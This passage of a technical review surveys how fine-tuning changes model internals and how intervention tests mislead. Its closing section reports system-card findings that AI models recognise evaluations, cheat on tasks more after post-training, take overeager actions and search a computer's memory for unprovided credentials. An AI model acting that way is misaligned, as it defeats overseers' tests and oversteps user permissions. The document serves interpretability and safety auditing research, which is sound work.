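In all three families, vectors from the base model transferred better than vectors from its descendant. One set, trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave the Qwen2.5-7B base model 0.74 of the possible gain but made the instruction-tuned version worse, with a score of −0.34.

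Formatting could explain part of the asymmetry. Starting each answer with "To" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10–11 percentage points, so a base model's own vectors may improve its accuracy a lot by changing how it begins its answers. An instruction-tuned model already begins its answers properly, so its vectors would lack this change, which the base model needs.

### Toxic vectors after preference training

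Two studies from 2024 show other ways in which fine-tuning can change behaviour while leaving the parts of a model recognisable. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability of a preferred continuation relative to a rejected one. They examined the MLP in each layer, whose output is a sum over neurons,

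$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i ,$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ fires, like an SAE's encoder row, and the value vector $v_i$ is what it adds, like a decoder direction.

Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote insults and swear words. After training, these vectors and all the model's other parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. Yet the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Small weight changes across many earlier layers together shifted the activations, so the neurons that write these vectors fired less.

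To test whether the toxic vectors still worked, the researchers multiplied seven toxic neurons' key vectors by 10, and toxicity returned to 0.458. In their formula, which omits bias terms, this scaling makes each neuron's coefficient about 10 times larger where it was already positive. The researchers describe it as enlarging the region of activation space that triggers the neurons, but the region stays the same because multiplying $k_i$ by 10 never changes the sign of $k_i \cdot x$. The result shows that the fine-tuned model's later layers still respond to toxic vectors, but not that they respond as strongly as before.

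Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. They set the activations of chosen neurons in the original model to those neurons' averages after DPO. The toxicity scores in the table are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
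|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, four large groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Changing the 256 neurons whose value vectors point most clearly towards toxicity produced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. Four large groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO, about half of all MLP neurons. Some of these neurons point towards toxicity and fire less than before, while others point away from it and fire more. Changing all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. It could exceed DPO's effect because it left out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rose.

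The main change in the features' causal role was in how strongly neurons fire, and therefore in how much they contribute. The value vectors kept their directions. Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity by patching, without altering any of the original model's weights, which suggests that no change in readout was necessary. The change in firing is a form of feature drift, spread over a very large number of neurons.

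### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Matched features can also truly correspond to each other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model was given the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and had to say what one of the boxes contained. The base model answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%, although neither had been trained on this task.

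Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in the base model that could do the task almost alone. (Attention heads are parallel units in a layer that copy information between tokens.) The team then tested the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model by replacing every other head's output with its average. The 72 heads kept 97% of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and 88–89% in the two arithmetic models. Random sets of heads scored close to zero.

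Next they tested what the heads do by patching in activations from a second prompt with different objects and box labels. When they patched certain heads in the middle of the process, the model named the object from the first prompt's list that was in the same position as the second prompt's answer. These heads therefore pass on the position of the answer, and later heads use it to fetch the object. The same groups of heads had the same functions in all four models.

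To find the source of the improvement, the researchers ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence about readout, because these heads act almost directly on the output, with little processing by later layers. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially. This is a better test, because the base model's own heads then have to use the copied information.

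The readout was thus similar enough for the base model to benefit from the fine-tuned model's signals. But the study covers one task, and it matches groups of heads rather than individual features. The arithmetic models' circuits also grew to about 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) lists several other studies in which fine-tuning reused or improved abilities that the base model already had.

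### Zhou's four-cell test

None of these experiments fully separates a change in the later layers from a change in the activations they receive. Zhou separates the two by running both models' later layers on both models' activations. Let $g_B$ and $g_D$ be the later layers of the base model and its descendant, starting about 60% of the way through the network. Both models continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens first differ. At that point, the margin $Y(h, g)$ is the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base model's token when the later layers $g$ run on the activations $h$.

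There are four combinations:

| | Base model's later layers | Descendant's later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | $Y(h_B, g_B)$ | $Y(h_B, g_D)$ |
| Descendant's activations | $Y(h_D, g_B)$ | $Y(h_D, g_D)$ |

Each row gives the effect of swapping in the descendant's later layers:

$$\Delta_B = Y(h_B, g_D) - Y(h_B, g_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(h_D, g_D) - Y(h_D, g_B).$$

The interaction is $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. If $C$ is near zero, the change in the later layers has about the same effect on either model's activations. If $C$ is positive, the change works better on the descendant's activations. All four runs use the descendant's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so a change in that last step cannot affect the result.

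Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the averages were $\Delta_B = 0.759$ and $\Delta_D = 2.439$ logits. The interaction is therefore

$$2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680 .$$

On the base model's activations, the descendant's later layers roughly doubled the odds of the descendant's token over the base model's token, and they made the descendant's token the most likely one in 22% of cases. On the descendant's activations, they multiplied those odds by about 11 and made its token the most likely one in 51% of cases. So the later layers changed in a way that matters even on the base model's activations, but about two-thirds of their effect depended on what the earlier layers had learned.

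### Seven descendants of one base model

The interaction varies greatly even among models with the same starting point. Zhou tested seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts.

| Descendant | Main training | Interaction, logits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | −0.535 |
| Tulu SFT | Imitation of example dialogues | 0.458 |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of reasoning | 1.391 |
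| Meta Instruct | General assistant | 1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | General assistant | 1.646 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT plus preference training | 1.732 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO plus reinforcement learning | 2.202 |

OpenMath2 is the clearest example of a changed readout, because its later layers had a large effect on maths prompts regardless of which model supplied the activations. R1-Distill, the fine-tuned model in the backtracking experiment, had a positive interaction, which makes it more plausible that the base model failed to backtrack partly because its activations lacked other signals. This support is only indirect, because Zhou used general prompts and began the later layers at layer 19, whereas Ward and colleagues steered at layer 10.

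Further training does not automatically create an interaction. Zhou continued training the base model on code in one run and on biomedical text in another. Predictions in both fields improved by almost 5%, but the interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283, so the interaction also depends on the prompts.

### Teaching the same answers with different cues

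The seven descendants differ in too many ways to show what causes an interaction. Zhou therefore fine-tuned pairs of models on identical answers and changed only how the prompt asked for them. Each answer came in one of four formats: plain, JSON, XML or reversed. The prompt named the format in ordinary language in one version and used a nonce code in the other, an invented label such as "DAX" whose meaning the model had to learn. After training, both versions followed the format in at least 99.8% of test cases.

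| Interaction, logits | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, nonce codes | 3.88 | 9.87 | 5.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary instructions | −4.55 | −6.22 | −3.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, nonce codes | −2.45 | −2.50 | 2.91 |

Learning the codes raised the interaction in every run, by 5.56 logits on average for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. This is probably because the base model's early layers can already recognise a request for JSON but have never learned what "DAX" means. The fine-tuned later layers can therefore act on the base model's activations when the request is for JSON. But if the fine-tuned model works out the meaning of "DAX" in its early layers, the base model's activations will lack that information.

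Two of the three Llama models still had negative interactions with the codes, so the experiment supports a claim about the difference but not the sign. Zhou also changed the comparison token during the analysis after finding that the two versions rarely used the same one. The increase remained when Zhou measured only the target's logit, at 2.15 for Qwen and 4.13 for Llama.

### Alignment and choice of tokens

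A mismatch in coordinates could create a false interaction, because each model's later layers would process the other's activations incorrectly. Correcting for Zhou's fitted rotation, described earlier, barely changed the average interaction, which largely rules out an overall rotation as the cause. This correction can't account for a few features that moved individually, but such moves are real effects of fine-tuning and should count toward the interaction.

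The average interaction was also positive at every boundary Zhou tested, from 40% of the way through the network to the final layer. It fell from about 1.7 logits to 0.34 over that range, as fewer layers after the boundary remained to differ.

The choice of tokens matters more. Zhou measured the interaction where the two models first disagree. It was 56% as large at random later disagreements, and 3% as large when Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed. The 1.680-logit figure therefore applies to points where fine-tuning changed the model's choice, not to the average token.

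### Later tokens as well as later layers

Models use features at later tokens as well as in later layers. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers.

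To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one version of the model into the other at selected tokens. From the middle layers on, copying activations at the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement, while copying those at the statement did not. In earlier layers, the statement's activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. Post-training had thus mostly changed how the model used information about the statement's truth.

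Post-training can also have the opposite effect. When Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, post-training on average made their answers worse at distinguishing the two, even though probes could distinguish them well. In two models with published intermediate checkpoints, the weights responsible for this decline were in the early layers, where they changed how the model processed the text at the tokens that came after it.

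A small amount of training can change how later layers use a feature. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. Adding the judgements improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it made the model rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Probes on the texts themselves changed little.

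The choice of boundary in Zhou's test affects what counts as readout. If a feature is present at layer 5 and fine-tuning changes how layer 8 uses it, a test with the boundary at layer 19 counts that as a change in the activations instead of in readout. An experimenter studying a particular feature should place the boundary directly after the layer where they measure it.

### A four-cell test for one feature

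Zhou's test swaps whole activations, so it does not show which features the later layers use differently. The same design could be applied to one matched feature, but none of the studies above has done this.

Suppose the feature has direction $d$ in both models and coefficients $z_B$ and $z_D$ on a given token. Let $r$ be the rest of the activation, after subtracting the feature's contribution. For either coefficient and either set of later layers, the feature's effect on the margin is

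$$E(z, g) = Y(r + z\,d,\; g) - Y(r,\; g).$$

The change from $E(z_B, g_B)$ to $E(z_D, g_D)$ then splits into three parts:

- **Firing:** $E(z_D, g_B) - E(z_B, g_B)$, the effect of the new coefficient on the old later layers.
- **Later use:** $E(z_B, g_D) - E(z_B, g_B)$, the effect of the new later layers with the old coefficient.
- **Interaction:** what remains of the total change after subtracting the other two parts.

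If the later layers are linear, the feature's effect is its coefficient times a weight, as in the toy example with two coordinates. Some possible results are:

| What fine-tuning changed | Coefficient | Weight | Total change | Firing | Later use | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout | 2 → 2 | 0 → 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the firing | 0 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, from existing values | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
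| Both, from zero | 0 → 2 | 0 → 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The third row has a positive interaction even though the readout is an ordinary multiplication, so an interaction does not necessarily mean that training adapted the later layers specifically to the new firing pattern. In the last row, ablating the feature in the base model has no effect, and neither change alone would give ablation an effect. Steering helps here because setting the coefficient to the same non-zero value in both models would reveal the new weight.

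The test takes only six runs, three for each of the two sets of later layers, on $r$, $r + z_B d$ and $r + z_D d$. A frozen SAE like the one in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* could supply both coefficients, provided that it still fits the fine-tuned model. If the feature's direction has changed too, the experimenter can replace $z_B d$ and $z_D d$ with the two models' full contributions. The firing part then measures the whole change in contribution.

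Choosing $r$ is harder, because the rest of the activation also differs between the models. The experimenter should run the test once with the base model's $r$ and once with the descendant's. If the later-use part changes a lot between the two, the readout depends on other features that fine-tuning altered. Either way, the three parts will not add up exactly to the difference between ordinary ablations in the two models, since that difference includes the change in $r$. The experimenter should also keep the results for each prompt separate, because Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect varies with its context.

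The experiments on the backtracking direction did not run one model's activations through the other model's later layers. An experimenter could feed the descendant's activations into the base model's layers after layer 10, with and without the added direction, and measure the logit of "wait" at the next token. If the direction still had no effect, the weights of those later layers would be the likely reason. If it raised the logit as much as it does in the descendant, the base model's later layers could already use the direction and had only lacked the activations that normally accompany it.

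## Where intervention tests mislead

Zhou's four-cell test runs one model's later layers on another model's activations, so those layers receive inputs they may never get in normal use. Steering and ablation can also produce unusual inputs, so any of these tests can show a difference between two matched features where there is none, or miss a real one.

### Activations the model never produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common interventions: adding a mean difference, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to changes in those directions, but it is harmful when it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays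 inactive on natural inputs.

They give a small example. A network reads four coordinates with three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

It assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Steering adds this difference to the class B activations.

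| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B activations into A. But in the first case, the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on. If fine-tuning had changed only $u_3$, steering would reveal a difference between the two models that never affects their normal behaviour.

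One proposed remedy is to move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In both cases here, that mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two class A activations, and the sum falls to 0. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect was an artefact. But the network doesn't assign the average to class A either, and the correction also removes the effect in the second case, where only a natural unit fired.

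Real networks have no such table to check against, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Liu and Chen tested interventions meant to change a verb from singular to plural, or a pronoun from "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see which interventions had relied on them.

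Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21–0.46 at detecting them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The false successes were therefore usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, probably because a planted pathway lets a small change in activations alter the decision.

Liu and Chen's alternative clamps each neuron in the later layers to the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their natural range, but 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

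In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In a small comparison of Qwen2.5-1.5B with its Instruct version, the counts were 0 of 591 and 1 of 599. These low rates suggest that hidden pathways through out-of-range neurons are rare, but they don't rule out pathways that stay in range. The same check caught 80–94% of false successes from the visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from the in-range ones.

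Interventions found by training deserve more suspicion. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping activations along it produces the expected answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with visible planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on pronouns relied mainly on those pathways. Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors and the maps behind misleading stitching results come from a similar kind of training.

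A control at a second location can rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3. The patched activations had a cosine of 0.999 with the originals at both tokens, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one and −1.4% at the other. The effect was therefore specific to one location, but this doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, which could also be specific to one location.

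Another option is to steer along a curve fitted to natural activations, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line pushed predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. Curves are less convenient for comparing two models, because each model has its own curve and the two no longer receive the same vector.

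### Equal vectors can be unequal doses

Suppose activations at some layer have length 50 in the base model and 100 in the fine-tuned model, and an experimenter adds a steering vector of length 25 to both. Transformers usually rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so the vector changes the rescaled activation roughly half as much in the fine-tuned model. The experimenter could mistake this difference for a weaker readout of the feature.

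*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by setting the strength as a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's own length:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vectors in the example have lengths 25 and 50.

Interventions scaled to the same fraction of activation length can still have unequal effects. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered the same models in ordinary chat and in agent tasks, where the model uses tools over several turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, reaching half the maximum effect required a steering strength of 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in agent tasks. Pinto found that differences in activation length did not explain such shifts across models.

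Testing only one intervention strength would have been misleading. In Llama, the effect in agent tasks was 0.067 times the effect in chat at the low end of the tested range and 1.108 times at the high end. All five cases in Pinto's main comparison showed a reversal like this, with the agent setting looking less steerable than chat at one strength and more steerable at another. Pinto compared contexts rather than base and fine-tuned models, but the same reversal can occur whenever two response curves have different midpoints.

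In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified transformer and proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall as steering gets stronger. The position of the peak depends on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. At the same steering strength, a base model might therefore be approaching its peak while its fine-tuned version is already past it.

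The remedy is to test many strengths in both models and compare the full curves, using random directions of the same length as a control. Even then, a fitted curve can mislead. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the response in agent tasks reached 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero by strength 43, after the output had become incoherent. The fit put the halfway point at 37, after the collapse. It suggested that agent tasks needed 20.4 more units of strength than chat, whereas the raw curves suggested 3.6 fewer. Pinto discarded the result. An auditor should ignore strengths at which either model stops writing coherent text.

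### Backup pathways and counterweights

Ablating a feature can hide its importance if other parts of the model compensate. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the feature and subtracts 2. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 1. If fine-tuning disables the later neuron, the same ablation lowers the logit by 3. The matched pair then fails Li's output test with an error of $(3-1)^2/1^2 = 4$. The test has detected a real change in the later neuron, but the feature's direct contribution to the logit is the same in both models.

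*Copy Suppression* (2023) found attention heads that oppose each other in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to repeat the right one of two names. Ablating the heads that supply the name makes later heads compensate. Two heads that normally push against the name accounted for 39% of this "self-repair". *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and incomplete.

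Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. They are counterweights that already oppose the signal, and ablation removes what they were opposing. To test this, the researchers used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. In each of four chat models, they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the true-or-false judgement, then set those neurons to a series of values. If $a$ is a neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

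$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

The dose is 1 for the neuron's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. Between 1 and −1, the effects of 68 of 81 later directions changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of them were counterweights. The effect of a component that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped. The base versions of the models behaved similarly, so fine-tuning did not create the counterweights. The study covers one task and picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

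Setting activations to zero can also mislead, because zero can be a different dose in each model. Suppose a neuron's activation in the base model is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The dose at zero is then $2(3-0)/(2-4) = -3$, three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. If the activations in the fine-tuned model are 4 and 0, zero is the false statement's value, a dose of −1. The same ablation is a much larger disturbance in the base model relative to the signal the neuron carries. The experimenter can instead use the same few doses in both models, chosen to fall between the neuron's two natural values.

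Detecting true backups, which carry the same information by another route, requires ablating several features together. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine features that fired on almost every prompt in a word-matching task, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This shows that the set matters, but not that every feature in it does.

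### Effects that change with the prompt

If ablating a feature raises a logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero, the same as if the later layers did not use the feature at all. This is a practical concern because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which steering towards some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect.

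Hoang and colleagues measured how often a feature's effects follow a simple pattern. They selected features that fired consistently on four kinds of prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule, and ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts. They then checked whether the resulting logit changes lay along one direction, along a few, or in several clusters.

| Pattern of logit changes | Features |
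|---|---|
| No defined geometry | 159 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 |
| One direction | 3 |
| A few shared dimensions | 3 |
| Total | 239 |

A feature that helps copy a word should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can do one consistent job without favouring any particular token. Features for factual attributes, such as the country a city is in, had somewhat more regular effects. Between 14% and 36% of those with enough data, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 of 10,632 had effects along a single direction.

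"No defined geometry" means that none of the study's categories fit. That result depends partly on the study's thresholds and doesn't prove that the effects were random. All the results also come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Even so, an average logit change would be a poor summary of most of these features. Matched features should be compared prompt by prompt, giving both models the same text.

Li's output error compares effects on each input before summing, so opposite effects cannot cancel, but a few large effects can still dominate it. Suppose a feature changes a logit by 10 on one prompt and by 0.1 on 99 others, while its match has the same effect on the first prompt and none on the rest. The error is $0.99/100.99 \approx 0.01$, well within Li's limit of 0.25, though the features disagree on 99 of 100 prompts. Listing the error for each prompt would show these disagreements.

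### Gradient shortcuts

Running a separate ablation for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the output measure at the current activation by the planned change in that activation. One backward pass gives estimates for every feature, but the estimates assume that the gradient stays constant as the activation changes.

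Suppose the loss is $(x-1)^2$ and the current activation is $x = 1.1$. The gradient is 0.2, so attribution patching predicts that setting $x$ to 0 will change the loss by $0.2 \times (-1.1) = -0.22$. The loss actually rises from 0.01 to 1, a change of $+0.99$. The estimate has the wrong sign because the gradient changes sign at $x = 1$, early in the move from 1.1 to 0.

McCann found errors of this kind in five small transformers trained on a bracket-matching task. The correlation between attribution patching's predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and was negative in three of the five models. In Pythia-70m it was 0.05. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path, had correlations above 0.9995 in the small models and 0.98 in Pythia. In the example above, the average gradient between 1.1 and 0 is −0.9, which gives the correct change of $-0.9 \times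 (-1.1) = 0.99$.

McCann acknowledges that this agreement is guaranteed, because summing the gradient along a path must give the total change. The agreement therefore confirms only that the calculation used enough steps. McCann also moved one component at a time in 32 steps, which takes more computation than ablating that component directly.

The failure may be less severe for single features. McCann ablated large components and measured the loss, whose gradient is small after training. Removing one feature is usually a smaller change, and the gradient of a logit need not be small. The correlations also rest on only ten components in each small transformer and six in Pythia. But attribution patching could be more accurate in one model than in the other, and that difference alone would look like an effect of fine-tuning. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist features in both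 models, then ablate those.

### Agreement beyond the interventions tried

Two models can respond identically to every intervention an experimenter runs and still respond differently to others. Suppose a feature with coefficient $x$ adds $x$ to a logit in the base model and $x + \max(0, x-3)$ in the fine-tuned one. Ablating the feature has the same effect in both models whenever the coefficient is at most 3. If the coefficient is steered up to 5, the feature adds 2 more to the logit in the fine-tuned model than in the base model.

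Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that even perfect test results can leave many interpretations of a network possible. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that each did the task perfectly alone, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found that 159 mappings of the algorithms' variables onto neurons passed every swap test.

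An auditor who found one perfect circuit in the base model and a different one in the fine-tuned model could wrongly report that the mechanism had changed, because both circuits might exist in both models. It is safer to test the same explanation in both models, as Prakash and colleagues did with their 72 attention heads. Méloux and colleagues worked with toy networks, and nobody can list every possible circuit in a language model. Their larger single-task networks had more valid explanations than their smaller ones, but training a network on several tasks reduced the number.

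*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the observed data. The method finds an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, runs it on the real system, and discards any candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention up to a chosen size can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to match the real system on all those interventions, including untried ones, within a stated tolerance.

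The method was tested on image classifiers that read three handwritten digits. In the images available to the auditor, a digit's colour closely followed whether the digit was large or small. Some networks had learned to use colour and others shape, but both kinds were highly accurate on these images, so the auditor could not tell them apart from the images alone. The method needed an average of 13.6 image edits to certify a network's behaviour on one image. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates.

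In three networks, researchers added a route that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, 97% of runs at the largest size tested ended with an invalid certificate. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so their predictions gave no reason to test it. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these certificates as invalid.

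The guarantee also requires a limited list of permitted interventions and a known correspondence between candidate explanations and parts of the network. Sparse autoencoders do not supply this correspondence for language models, but an auditor can check randomly chosen interventions without it. To have a 95% chance of catching an explanation that fails on 5% of interventions, the auditor needs about $\ln(20)/0.05 \approx 60$ checks. The same calculation works for a matched pair, where the auditor compares the two features' effects instead of a prediction and a result. It covers only the prompts, strengths and types of intervention from which the auditor samples.

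## What a model diff can tell an auditor

Before releasing a model, AI developers use model diffing to check what training changed. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one such check in detail. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model, most of which cover only behaviour. Anthropic also examined the model's internals, in what it believed was the first such audit of a frontier language model before release.

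### How Anthropic tracked evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, test results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs included more and more remarks that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic looked for a corresponding change inside the model.

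The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it fitted other snapshots about as well. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model in three steps:

1. Rank the features by how much their average coefficient changed, separately for each set of prompts.
2. Inspect the top features, using the texts on which each fires most strongly and the tokens that its direction promotes.
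3. Steer with some of them to see whether they affect behaviour.

On "honeypot" prompts, which tempt the model into misconduct, the feature that rose most responds to fake or suspicious content, and a feature for machine-generated text ranked ninth. The researchers measured these prompts without the model's replies, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. But the top ten also included features for word fragments and for colons in data files. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all the top features concerned the formatting of conversations, so someone still had to judge which changes mattered.

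For the steering step, the researchers pushed the model away from 14 directions related to evaluation awareness. Only four were features from the diff. Six were SAE features found in other ways, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Replies that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
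|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random SAE features of the same length produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the model. The fake-content feature also made the model behave worse in longer simulated conversations, where its effect was clearly larger than that of random features. These results are good evidence that some representations of evaluation awareness help keep the final model from misbehaving, at least in some tests.

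Anthropic's repeat of the experiment on an earlier snapshot bears most directly on matched features. Steering away from the same kinds of direction increased misaligned actions more in the earlier snapshot than in the final model. So the features from the diff had grown stronger during training, but the model's good behaviour had come to depend less on evaluation awareness, which is the opposite of what the ranking alone would have suggested. However, the earlier snapshot already misbehaved occasionally, so less steering may have been enough to make it misbehave more often. The experiment also doesn't show whether the later layers had changed or only the activations they received.

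### Diffing in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a section on white-box model diffing. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, describes an attempt that mostly failed. The researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut each off just before the misconduct, and had both the pretrained and post-trained models continue it. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased modestly.

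Tracing these changes to particular features was difficult because the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. There was also no clear correlation between a feature's steering effect and how much its activation had shifted. In some cases, searching the training data for phrases from the misconduct was more useful.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence from a frontier model that ranking features by activation change is a poor guide to their causal importance. But it is a brief remark, with no figures for how many features the researchers tested or how much the effects changed.

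The same card describes a feature whose effect is hard to infer from its strength. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Steering away from a feature for unsafe code made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the feature also suppressed the search, because the model identified the danger and refused. An auditor who saw only that this feature had become stronger could not tell whether to expect more misconduct or more refusals.

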